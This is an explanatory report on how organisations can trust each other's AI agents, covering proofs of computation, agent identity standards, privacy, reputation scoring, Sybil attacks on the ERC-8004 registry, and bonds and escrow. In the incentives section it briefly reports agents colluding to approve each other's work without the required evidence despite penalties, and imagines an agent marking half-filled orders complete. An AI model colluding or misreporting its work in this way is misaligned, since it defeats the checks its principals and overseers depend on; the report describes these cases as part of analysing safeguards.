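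A zero-knowledge proof works without special hardware. It shows mathematically that a result came from a specified computation while keeping the private inputs secret. For example, the supplier could prove, without revealing its costs, that it calculated a discount using the agreed formula. ERC-8004 also allows a simpler method, in which independent validators run the task again and may lose a bond if they report dishonestly. This is easiest when the same input always gives the same output, which isn't always true of language models.

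All three methods have drawbacks. Attestation needs suitable processors, and flaws in the hardware or its supply chain can undermine it. Zero-knowledge proofs need specialists to express the task in a provable form, and each proof takes computing time to generate. An attacker can also flood a service with proofs that take a lot of computing to check. Hu and Rong list these drawbacks without measuring them, but consider them serious enough to reserve proofs for high-impact steps. The extra computing needed for re-running is easier to estimate. If three validators repeat a task, the total is about four times the computing needed to do it once.

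A supplier can also choose what to prove. If it did 18 of 20 jobs well, it might provide flawless records of those 18 and none of the other two, so the buyer has to specify in advance which actions need a proof.

The larger limitation is that, in Hu and Rong's words, "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". Suppose the supplier instructs its agent to deliver short whenever a customer seems unlikely to count the bags. An attestation could truthfully show that a well-known model ran, unmodified, with exactly the supplier's instructions, but that would be no evidence that the agent's goals fit the buyer's. The buyer could ask to see the instructions, but even an honest supplier would have good reason to refuse, since they may include its lowest acceptable price.

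### Where the standards stand

Most of these mechanisms predate AI agents. As of December 2026, no finished standard exists for combining them when agents from different organisations interact.

At the IETF, much of the argument is about whether agents need new protocols. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that needs an identity. The IETF's minutes (2026) of a June discussion of their draft record the view that "AI is software" and that nobody is starting from scratch. In July, the IETF's *WIMSE Welcome and Chair Updates* reported that the working group on workload identity had not yet considered adopting the draft. By December, the group had a draft on the Agent Identity Management System, the model Kasselman and colleagues had proposed, which Flanagan (2026) links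 to in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* A working-group draft is a text the group has agreed to work on and is not yet an approved standard.

Standards for delegation are less developed. The IETF's minutes (2026) of a June meeting on OAuth list seven drafts on the mechanics of delegation and record the question of whether it is too early to combine them. Flanagan found two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth.

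*Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), one of the more practical drafts, describes how a service could decide once to trust a platform that hosts agents, then accept the platform's agents without registering each one. Its co-authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf, not those acting for a user or another principal.

Tracing a chain after the event is also at an early stage. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes records that would let an investigator reconstruct everything from the user's intent to the final action. The IETF declined a request for an exploratory session on the subject in July (Kühlewind, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), though Flanagan reports that a session took place at its San Francisco meeting later in the year.

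In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to issue and revoke keys. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses. In October, NIST turned to design principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The hardest case for a buyer is an external agent from an untrusted source. NIST's project doesn't cover such agents, although later stages may, according to *Shaping the Future of AI Security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

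*DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), from an industry body called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, addresses that case more directly. It describes a specification, donated in March by the identity company Vouched, that expresses each delegation as a signed credential with an explicit scope. An organisation can start with the identifiers it already uses, then add delegation credentials and revocation, and eventually full audit records. The foundation says organisations can verify each other's agents without coordinating first. This is plausible for checking a signature or a spending limit, but the buyer must still decide whether to trust an issuer it has never heard of.

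The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents their own logins, tied to the user's identity. NIST says this work is in its early phases.

The tools companies use today cover less than any of these plans. Edwards found that the most downloaded identity tool for agents was Web Bot Auth, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. A website can use it to identify the agent making a request, but not to find out whom the agent acts for or what that person authorised.

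The case for reusing existing standards is strong for most of the check, because signatures, certificates and short-lived tokens work the same way for agents as for other software. The case is weaker for chains of delegation between organisations with no prior agreement, because with existing tools C must rely on claims from an issuer it may not know.

### The privacy objection

Better identification also makes it easier to track people. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal all of this, far more than a record of visits to airline websites would. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, different services could combine what they know about its user. Delegation chains can also pass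 the user's identity and purpose to every company in the chain.

The main reply is that someone has to answer for an agent that overspends or leaks confidential data. Flanagan accepts that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents. But liability only requires that an investigator can find the responsible person after something goes wrong, not that the agent name that person to every service it visits.

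A service can often check authority without knowing who gave it. A hotel might need evidence that a customer has authorised a payment of up to $200, and an issuer could sign that evidence without including the customer's name. Hu and Rong accept pseudonyms when little is at stake. For riskier actions, they want a link to a legal entity, or a pseudonym that still allows the injured party to seek redress. A pseudonym protects privacy only if the agent uses a different one with each service, but this also makes it easier for the agent to escape a bad reputation.

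NIST's warning about shared passwords suggests another reply. Without good credentials for agents, many people will let their agents log in as them, so the service will see the person's own account anyway. A credential that reveals only the agent's authority would be better.

These replies answer the objection only if designers limit what each party learns. The buyer and the supplier are companies that want to know each other, so they lose little by exchanging names. The courier needs a delivery address and evidence that the buyer agreed to the delivery, but not the price of the coffee or the name of the employee who ordered it. For consumers, an issuer could record which person uses each pseudonym and disclose this only in a dispute. That would protect people from the services they visit, but they would have to trust the issuer instead.

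## Deciding how far to rely on reputation

The buyer may have confirmed that an agent acts for the coffee supplier, but it still doesn't know whether the supplier will deliver in full. The obvious evidence is past conduct. The buyer has its own record of 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones, other companies may have records too, and public registries hold ratings from strangers. The buyer's own record is the most reliable because no outsider could have inflated it.

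### Scoring a supplier from direct experience

The Beta rule, named after a probability distribution, turns a record into a number:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The supplier scores 19/22, or 0.86, which estimates the chance that its next job goes well. The 1 added to the number of good jobs and the 2 added to the total come from assuming that, before the first job, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. A supplier with no record therefore scores 0.5, and one good job raises this to 0.67 rather than to 1.

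Whether a score of 0.86 is good enough depends on how much the buyer could gain or lose. Suppose the buyer makes $50 when an order arrives in full and loses $200 when it arrives short. The buyer breaks even at a score of 0.8, because four profits of $50 cover one loss of $200. At 0.86, the buyer can expect to make about $15 per order, so it should place the next order.

The amount of evidence matters as well as the score. Another supplier with 180 good jobs and 20 bad ones has the same 90% success rate as the coffee supplier and a similar score, 0.90. But under the rule's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that this supplier's true rate is between 85% and 93%, while the range for the coffee supplier is 70% to 97%. The wider range matters little for a single order, where the expected profit depends only on the score, but it matters a lot if the buyer wants to commit to 100 orders. The buyer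 would lose about $2,500 at a true rate of 70% and make about $4,250 at 97%.

The buyer can avoid most of that risk by ordering one delivery at a time and updating the score after each one. Two more failures would lower the coffee supplier's score to 0.79, just below the break-even point, and the buyer could stop ordering. The supplier with the longer record would still score 0.89 after two more failures.

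The rule also assumes that every job has the same chance of success. A dishonest supplier can fill 99 small orders properly, cheat on one large order, and still have a score of 0.98. The buyer can partly protect itself by keeping separate records for small and large orders, though the record for large orders will be short. A record is also weaker evidence once the operator has replaced the model behind its agent.

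### Passing trust on through a network

A buyer with no record of its own can draw on its trust network, for example through EigenTrust. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presented the algorithm for file-sharing networks, where some participants answered requests with fake files.

Each participant i scores participant j by subtracting its bad dealings with j from its good ones, with negative scores counted as zero. A buyer that has had 18 good dealings and 2 bad ones with a coffee supplier gives it a score of 18 − 2 = 16. Participant i then divides this score by the total of all its scores to get cᵢⱼ, the share of its trust that goes to j. If the buyer's only other supplier has a score of 48, the coffee supplier gets 16/64, or 25%, of the buyer's trust.

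The final scores satisfy this formula:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

- t is the list of scores, one per participant, which add up to 1.
- C is the table of trust shares, in which row i holds the shares that participant i gives to the others. The ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, so that Cᵀt adds up the trust each participant receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it.
- p is a list of starting weights, which also add up to 1. Only participants that someone has decided to trust in advance have a weight above zero.
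- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much p counts.

Since t appears on both sides of the formula, a computer starts with t = p and reapplies it until the scores barely change. This took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 participants.

A small case shows how much depends on p. Group A contains agents A1 and A2, which trust each other, and group B contains B1 and B2, which also trust each other. There is one link between the groups: A2 has dealt with B1 and divides its trust equally between B1 and A1. Let a be 0.2 and put all of p on A1. The formula becomes:

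- t(A1) = 0.8 × 0.5 × t(A2) + 0.2
- t(A2) = 0.8 × t(A1)
- t(B1) = 0.8 × (0.5 × t(A2) + t(B2))
- t(B2) = 0.8 × t(B1)

The solution is 0.29 for A1, 0.24 for A2, 0.26 for B1 and 0.21 for B2, so group B holds 47% of all the trust. The table gives group B's share for other links and other values of p. In the last row, B2 also divides its trust equally, between B1 and A1.

| Links between the groups | All of p on A1 | Half on A1, half on B1 | All of p on B1 |
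|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| A2 trusts B1 | 47% | 74% | 100% |
| A2 trusts B1, and B2 trusts A1 | 32% | 50% | 68% |

With no links between the groups, the starting weight p alone determines how trust is divided between them. With one link, group A gets 53% of the trust if p is on A1 and none if p is on B1, even though the dealings are the same. With two links the gap is smaller, but each group still gets about twice as much trust when p is on its own member.

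Kamvar and colleagues suggest starting with a very small number of trusted participants, such as the designers of the network. That works for a file-sharing network with one set of designers. Two separate companies have no such group in common, so whoever runs the calculation for them decides whose view counts. If the ratings are public, each company can run the calculation itself, using the participants it trusts as p. The same agent will then have two different scores, each correct for the p that company chose.

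The table also shows that a group gains by never vouching for outsiders. When all of p is on A1, group B's share falls from 47% to 32% once B2 starts trusting A1, because some of the trust flows back to group A. Colluding participants can exploit this by vouching only for one another. Raising a to 0.5 limits the damage, cutting group B's share in the one-link case from 47% to 14%, but the scores then mostly reflect the opinions of the participants chosen in advance.

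In simulations of about 100 participants, Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust worked well against simple collusion. When 40% of participants colluded to spread fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without it and about 10% with it. Honest mistakes account for part of that 10%.

EigenTrust did worse against spies, which uploaded only good files and used the reputation they earned to vouch for partners that uploaded fakes. To spread 5,000 fake files, the attackers had to supply about 400 good ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker mixed good and fake files itself. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) also found that EigenTrust performed poorly when two kinds of malicious participants cooperated.

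Spies succeed because EigenTrust assumes that a participant that deals honestly also recommends honestly. A supplier could exploit the same assumption by setting up a front company that deals honestly but exists mainly to recommend the supplier.

### Fake identities and fresh starts

Two attacks are easy when new identities are free. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence, for example by writing hundreds of reviews of itself. In whitewashing, a party with a bad record abandons its identity and returns under a new one.

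EigenTrust is vulnerable to fake and disposable identities because it has to give newcomers a chance. In the simulations, a participant looking for a file had a 10% chance of choosing someone with a score of zero. An attacker can fill this pool with fake identities and discard each one after using it to upload a fake file. If 1,000 fakes compete with ten honest newcomers, the honest ones are chosen about 1% of the time. Kamvar and colleagues recommend making newcomers do some work before they join, such as solving a puzzle that computers can't solve, but that puzzle would also keep out honest AI agents.

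*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that when new identities are easy to get, someone ends up worse off. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Some players leave after every round and new ones replace them, and everyone can look up what each name has done.

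When players can't change names, they can keep full cooperation stable by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat in every round, return under a new name and earn a payoff of 2 each time.

Players can prevent this by making newcomers pay dues, meaning that established players cheat newcomers at first and the newcomers put up with it. A player who cheats an established partner then gains an extra 1, but in the next round, under a new name, loses 1 instead of earning 1. Cheating therefore leaves the player worse off, as long as the player is likely to still be in the game.

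In theory, harsher rules could spare newcomers these dues. For example, everyone could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accident would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a small, steady rate of mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than the one in which newcomers pay dues. Software that gets two jobs in 20 wrong makes mistakes often enough for this to matter.

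The coffee supplier gains an extra $200 from each short delivery, so a new name has to cost more than that to deter cheating. If new suppliers, including honest ones, earned $50 instead of $100 on each of their first five orders, a new name would cost $250. That would be enough if the buyer noticed the first short delivery, but not if it noticed only the third, when the supplier would already have gained $600.

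Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to dues. An entry fee lets others trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out participants with little to gain, such as a small roaster that expects only two orders. The other is an identifier that each person can get only once in each setting. An issuer checks who the person is, then gives them a pseudonym that nobody else can connect to their real name. This would solve much of the problem with pseudonyms raised in the discussion of privacy, because a person could use different names in different markets but couldn't start over under a new name in any of them.

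For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, because a company can start a thousand agents in an afternoon but would need money and paperwork to register a thousand companies.

### What happened on ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard with public registries for agents, is the largest test so far of reputation among strangers. It launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. Its Identity Registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent. Its Reputation Registry stores each piece of feedback as a number, with two optional labels and an optional link to a file with details such as proof of payment. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet in use when researchers examined the system.

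*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, published in June 2026 and revised in October, covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
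| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of the 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000 had both a valid file and a declared service. Many of the rest were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. A single template, which describes a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", accounted for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

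The researchers set four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it:

- the ratings behind it measure the same thing on the same scale
- a few dishonest ratings can't move it far
- each rating reflects a real dealing
- manipulating it costs more than the manipulation can earn

They tested the plain average of an agent's ratings and concluded that it meets none of them.

The simplest problem is that ratings don't share a scale. Some reviewers on Base used the rating field to record revenue in dollars, with values up to about 5,000. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Averaging only ratings with the same label therefore doesn't help much.

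The registry accepts ratings from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so a single rating can move an agent's average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Suppose the registry rejected anything outside 0 to 100. An attacker could still raise an average by adding top ratings. The number needed is

k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ), rounded up

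where n is the number of existing ratings, m is their average, τ is the target and v_max is the highest rating allowed. With 20 ratings that average 80, reaching 90 takes 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 top ratings. On Base these would cost about $0.05. For the typical agent in the data, one top rating was enough to reach 90.

To compare this with what an attacker could gain, the researchers looked at payments to agents on Base. Among agents with attributable payments, the median total was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. The comparison is rough, because an attacker who improves an agent's score doesn't earn everything the agent has ever received. With so little money involved, few people had much reason to attack. But an attack would cost just as little if agents began to handle $1,000 orders.

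Almost no ratings came with evidence of an interaction, such as a payment or a task number. Reviewers might have left this evidence out, so the researchers also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. This makes it unlikely that most reviewers were paying customers, although the check would miss anyone who used a free service, paid in another way or paid from a different wallet.

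For agents rated on more than one blockchain, the study found no significant correlation between their scores on different blockchains. If the scores measured quality, an agent that scored well on one blockchain should usually score well on another. This may be partly because reviewers on each blockchain rate different things on different scales. The links between registrations are also the agents' own unverified claims. Either way, the buyer can't use an agent's score on one blockchain to predict its score on another.

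### How many of the reviewers were fake

The Sybil count is the study's most striking result and also the most open to doubt. A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. The researchers traced who first supplied it and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same wallet, even across blockchains. They ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

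Two strangers who fund their wallets from the same cryptocurrency exchange could also look like one person, because an exchange often pays out withdrawals from a few large wallets. These are usually ordinary wallets, not smart contracts. The paper and its appendices don't describe removing exchange wallets, so the number of flagged reviewers could be too high. It could also be too low, because a careful attacker can fund each wallet from a different source.

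The payment records add to the doubt. On Base, 770 ratings claimed a proof of payment, and the researchers flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. They conclude that a claimed proof means little, since a reviewer can write anything in that field. But they matched 669 of the proofs to real payments, almost all of which went into the escrow account of a single marketplace, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings refer to real payments. The study doesn't establish whether the reviewers were paying themselves through the marketplace or the marketplace was funding its customers' wallets, which would make real customers look like a Sybil group.

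Other evidence doesn't depend on exchanges. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, which was 74% of all the ratings on that blockchain. Of these ratings, 73% were exactly 70, and it's hard to believe the wallets belonged to 20 independent customers. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Because of the rule about smart contracts, these wallets had no effect on the headline count.

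But the Base example covers only 800 of 122,798 ratings, so the claim that over 90% of reviewers on Base were Sybils still depends mostly on the funding rule. The conclusion about BNB Smart Chain is better supported.

A shared funder also doesn't prove an intent to deceive. A company might run many wallets to check automatically whether agents are online. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings did raise scores, by a median of 7 points in one of the paper's tables and 11 in another, among agents that also had unflagged ratings. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered scores by about 10 points, which someone promoting an agent wouldn't want. But even if the motive was innocent, hundreds of ratings from one operator represent only one opinion.

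### The designers' reply

The ERC-8004 standard warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, so it is fair to say that the raw average was never meant to be relied on. The standard describes the registry as a public store of ratings in a common format, on which other organisations would build scoring systems, including systems that rate the reviewers. In the deployed version, anyone who asks the registry for an average has to specify which reviewers to include.

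*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* acknowledges this position but says the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. Some scoring services do exist. Helixa, for example, ignores the raw average and calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base. Any such service still has to rely on ratings that cost a fraction of a cent and rarely come with evidence.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the design. A public record that anyone can analyse is useful, and a standard that fixed one scoring method in 2026 would probably have fixed a bad one. But the reply doesn't help a buyer that has to choose a supplier today. To filter the reviewers, the buyer needs a list of reviewers it trusts, and choosing that list is the same problem as choosing p in EigenTrust. So a buyer can get useful information from the registry only if it already knows some honest reviewers.

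### Possible repairs

The study recommends that the standard give each label a unit and a permitted range, and that the registry enforce them. This would stop reviewers from mixing dollars with percentages and would block the rating of −155,000. An early draft of the standard limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The deployed version doesn't require authorisation. Prior authorisation would make it harder for rivals to attack an agent with fake reviews, but it wouldn't stop an operator from authorising its own fake customers.

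The study also recommends replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. A median protects against a single absurd rating but not against many fake ones. If an agent has 20 ratings of 80, then 20 fake ratings of 100 raise both the median and the average to 90.

Medians also hide occasional failures. If the buyer rated each good job 100 and each bad job 0, the supplier's median would be 100 whether two or nine of its 20 jobs were bad. For jobs that either succeed or fail, the Beta rule is more informative.

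Fake ratings would still be cheap if the registry required proof of payment. The registry would accept a rating only after checking for itself that the reviewer had paid the agent, but an operator can pay its own agent and get the money back. The network fee is about a quarter of a cent per payment, based on the figures that Ling and colleagues collected for x402, so the 20 fake ratings would cost about 11 cents instead of 5.

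Requiring public proof of payment would deter more attackers if each sale also carried a fee that they couldn't recover. With a 2% marketplace commission, for example, a fake $1,000 order would cost the attacker $20. But the proof would also let honest companies' competitors see who buys from whom.

Each reviewer's ratings need a limit, because one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit for each wallet achieves little when wallets are free, since a reviewer can create more. The study suggests a limit for each funder, but if the funder is an exchange, thousands of unrelated customers would have to share one limit.

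A limit for each principal is better. Credentials make this possible because they let a reviewer prove which company it acts for. If verifying a company cost $50, the 20 fake ratings would cost $1,000. But someone has to decide which credential issuers to accept, so the registry would no longer be open to complete strangers.

ERC-8107, another proposal on Ethereum's site for standards, describes a web of trust instead of using averages. Agents sign endorsements of one another. An endorsement is either marginal or full, and the agent that gives it can restrict it to one kind of task. The buyer chooses a gatekeeper, such as its trade association, and sets a minimum level. It accepts a supplier if a chain of endorsements leads from the gatekeeper to the supplier and every link meets the minimum. The gatekeeper can also deny an agent, which blocks every chain from the gatekeeper through that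 agent, no matter who else endorses it.

This is a good defence against Sybil attacks. If a thousand fake agents endorse one another, it has no effect unless someone on a chain from the gatekeeper endorses one of them. ERC-8107 is stricter in one respect than OpenPGP, the encryption standard it takes the idea from. OpenPGP accepts a key if enough people give it marginal (weak) endorsements, but ERC-8107 doesn't add these up.

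One careless endorsement can let a bad supplier in, and the risk is higher in longer chains. If each endorsement is right nine times out of ten and the errors are independent, a chain of three is right only 73% of the time. That is below the 80% the buyer needs to break even, so the buyer should prefer short chains.

Endorsements also belong to names, which people can sell. Whoever buys a well-endorsed name inherits its endorsements, so a dishonest supplier could buy a good reputation. The proposal recommends that endorsements for high-stakes tasks expire within 90 days and that users watch for changes of ownership, but a new owner could still place or accept many orders in that time. ERC-8004 has a similar problem because its identities are also transferable.

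### Combining the buyer's record with other evidence

Even without better registries, the buyer can use the Beta rule to combine its own record with reports from companies it knows, as long as it gives those reports less weight than its own record. Suppose a partner reports 40 good jobs by the supplier and no bad ones, and the buyer counts each reported job as a quarter of one of its own. The report then adds ten good jobs, and the supplier's score rises from 0.86 to 29/32, or 0.91. If the partner had reported 30 good jobs and 10 bad ones, the score would have fallen to 0.83.

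The buyer should also cap each partner's contribution, perhaps at the equivalent of ten jobs. Otherwise a partner that reported 1,000 good jobs would outweigh the buyer's own experience.

This calculation should exclude anonymous ratings. If the buyer counted 20 perfect ratings from unknown wallets as 20 good jobs, the score would rise to 0.93, and the supplier could buy that increase on Base for about five cents. Public ratings may still help the buyer find suppliers to investigate.

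The buyer has to judge the weight for each partner at first, but can learn it by keeping a second record of how well that partner's recommendations turn out. If six of the eight suppliers that a partner recommended performed well, its score as a recommender is 7/10, whatever its score as a supplier. EigenTrust combines these two scores, but this method keeps them separate. A front company that delivers perfectly and recommends a cheat would keep its good score for deliveries, but its recommendations would soon lose their influence.

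## Making honest dealing pay on both sides

A good record helps the buyer choose a supplier, but it doesn't change what the supplier gains by cheating. The buyer can try to change the incentives so that the supplier gains more by delivering in full.

### Three sets of interests

Incentives can go wrong in the agent's behaviour, in its principal's profit, or in the two groups' combined welfare. A full delivery earns the supplier $100 and the buyer $50, for a total of $150. A short delivery earns the supplier $300 but costs the buyer $200, for a total of $100. The supplier therefore gains $200 by cheating, while the combined total falls by $50.

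Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. An agent that follows instructions perfectly only helps a dishonest supplier cheat more reliably. An honest supplier's agent may still mark half-filled orders as complete because its instructions stress closing orders quickly. And two sellers with obedient agents may both profit from high prices at their customers' expense.

A penalty works only if it reaches someone who responds to it. A fine gives the supplier a reason to rewrite its agent's instructions, replace the model or check deliveries itself. The agent has no money, so the simplest way to penalise it is to tell it that it has lost points, which is unreliable. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without the required evidence. Once each such approval carried a 10-point penalty, the pairs still approved each other's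 work in 66%, 100% and 98% of rounds, depending on the model, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without the penalty.

Threatening to remove an agent is not a dependable way to keep it honest. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) asked agents to vote on laws that would remove them from their group. A single sentence of framing in the prompt could move their approval from 2.5% to 91%. Penalizing the agent's principal is better, but this also fails if the principal is a shell company with nothing to lose.

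### When repeated trade is enough

The easiest penalty for a buyer to impose is to stop ordering. Whether this deters the supplier depends on two numbers. The first, δ (delta), is the weight the supplier gives to the next order's profit compared with this one's. If the buyer has a 10% chance of stopping after each order for unrelated reasons, δ is about 0.9 and the supplier can expect about ten orders in all. The second, p, is the chance that the buyer catches a short delivery and ends the trade.

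An honest supplier earns 100 + 100δ + 100δ² and so on, which adds up to 100/(1 − δ). A supplier that always cheats earns $300 each time until the buyer stops ordering. Honesty pays if

100/(1 − δ) ≥ 300/(1 − δ(1 − p))

This simplifies to p ≥ 2(1 − δ)/δ, where the 2 is the extra gain from cheating ($200) divided by the honest profit ($100). A supplier that cheats only occasionally faces the same threshold, because each short delivery puts the same future profits at risk.

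If the buyer catches every short delivery, δ must be at least 2/3. At 2/3, the expected number of orders is three, and three honest orders earn as much as one dishonest one. With δ at 0.9, p must be at least 0.22, so the buyer could count the bags in one delivery out of four, chosen at random. With δ at 0.6, even checking every delivery is not enough.

The calculation assumes that the supplier never knows which order will be the last, because it could safely cheat on that one. It also assumes that the buyer really would leave. The buyer makes $50 on each full delivery, so the supplier may guess that a buyer with no other source of coffee will put up with some cheating.

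Cheating is harder to deter when the buyer also leaves over honest mistakes, because an honest supplier then has less future trade to lose. Suppose mistakes by the supplier's software give an honest supplier a one-in-ten chance of losing the trade after each order. Being honest is then worth about $526 over the whole relationship instead of $1,000, and p has to rise from 0.22 to 0.52 to deter cheating. The buyer does better to ask for a replacement when something goes wrong, and to leave only when bad deliveries become more frequent than mistakes can explain.

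### How large a bond has to be

A supplier that doesn't expect to come back has no future trade to lose, so the buyer can ask for a bond instead. Suppose cheating gains the supplier $200, and there is a 25% chance that the buyer can prove it. A bond of B dollars then costs a cheat 0.25 × B on average. Cheating stops paying when this reaches $200, so the smallest sufficient bond is

gain ÷ chance of detection = $200 ÷ 0.25 = $800

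The chance of detection has to include the chance that the judge accepts the buyer's evidence. If the buyer has good evidence of 25% of short deliveries and the judge accepts it 80% of the time, the real chance of detection is 20% and the bond must be $1,000.

False accusations also raise the bond needed, because only the difference between a cheat's risk of losing it and an honest supplier's risk deters cheating. If honest suppliers lose their bond 5% of the time, the bond must be $200 ÷ (0.25 − 0.05) = $1,000. This costs an honest supplier $50 per order on average, half its profit. If the error rate is 10%, the bond must be $1,333 and costs an honest supplier $133 per order on average, which is more than it earns, so no supplier would take the order, honest or not. A bond therefore works only if the judge is fairly accurate. The buyer also shouldn't receive the whole bond, or it could profit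 from false complaints. It could receive the $250 that a short delivery costs it, while the rest goes to someone with no part in the dispute.

The formula covers one order at a time. If the supplier can fill sixty orders before anyone looks at the first complaint, it can gain $12,000 by cheating, and a single $800 bond won't deter it. A separate bond for each order would tie up $48,000. A large distributor could borrow that, but a small roaster probably couldn't, even if it's honest.

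The buyer can ease this burden by dropping the bond once the trade becomes regular. With δ at 0.9 and a 25% chance of detection, a supplier that cheats without a bond in place loses $225 of future profit on average, which is more than the $200 it gains. The bond matters most for the first few orders and for suppliers that sell only once.

### When partners rarely meet twice

Some agents deal with so many others that they seldom meet the same one again, and their deals are often too small to justify a bond. Cooperation can still be worthwhile if each company treats others according to how those others have treated third parties, which is called indirect reciprocity. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study the evolution of cooperation mathematically, derived a simple condition for it in 1998.

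Suppose that helping someone costs c and is worth b to the recipient, and that everyone helps unless they know that the other party has refused to help. Let q be the chance that a partner knows your record. A company that always refuses saves c each time, but it loses b whenever a partner knows what it has done, which costs it qb on average. Helping pays if qb is greater than c, or

q > c/b

Suppose answering another company's request for a reference takes $20 of staff time and is worth $100 to the company that asked. Answering pays only if partners know each other's records more than 20% of the time. The threshold is much higher for the coffee order, where delivering in full costs the supplier $200 more than delivering short and is worth $250 to the buyer. If companies took turns buying and selling, and the only punishment for cheating was a short delivery in return, partners would have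 to know each other's records more than 80% of the time.

Even when everyone knows every agent's record, cooperation can last only if agents care enough about future rounds. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that it can last if agents give the next round at least c/b times the weight of the current one. But universal cheating is also stable under the same conditions, so the right incentives make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If everyone knows when the game will end, self-interested players cheat from the first round.

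Companies also need to agree on what counts as bad conduct. The simplest scoring rule counts every refusal against a company, even a refusal to help a known cheat, so a company that punishes cheats damages its own record. More careful rules take the partner's record into account. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), for example, an agent's new reputation depends on what it did, its own previous reputation and its partner's reputation. Agents in that model give the benefit of the doubt to partners whose record they can't see, which helps newcomers but also helps anyone who has just changed names.

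### Other ways to change the incentives

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's $1,000 until the buyer has counted the bags, which also assures the supplier that the money exists. If the third party returns the whole payment after a proven short delivery, escrow works like a $1,000 bond, and the buyer needs to catch only one short delivery in five to deter cheating. If it returns only $200 for the missing coffee, a supplier caught cheating is no worse off than an honest one, so it has an incentive to try. But a full refund lets the buyer get free coffee by complaining falsely. Escrow works less well for data, since a buyer can't give back information it has already read.

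A binding commitment prevents a company from breaking its word later. The supplier could put money into a program on a blockchain that pays the buyer $250 whenever a warehouse scanner counts fewer than 18 bags. Nobody has to go to court, but the program relies entirely on the scanner, which the supplier may control. The program would also pay out after an accidental scanning error unless it had an appeal process. Companies can also commit themselves to threats. If a supplier's agent could not accept less than $1,200, the buyer would have to pay at least that much or give up the deal.

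A mediator makes the decisions for both sides according to rules they know in advance. It might pay for the coffee and ship all 18 bags if both companies have handed over control, and do neither if only one has. The companies don't have to worry about each other backing out, because neither can change course afterwards. But the mediator needs control of the warehouse as well as the payment, so this works better for trading digital goods.

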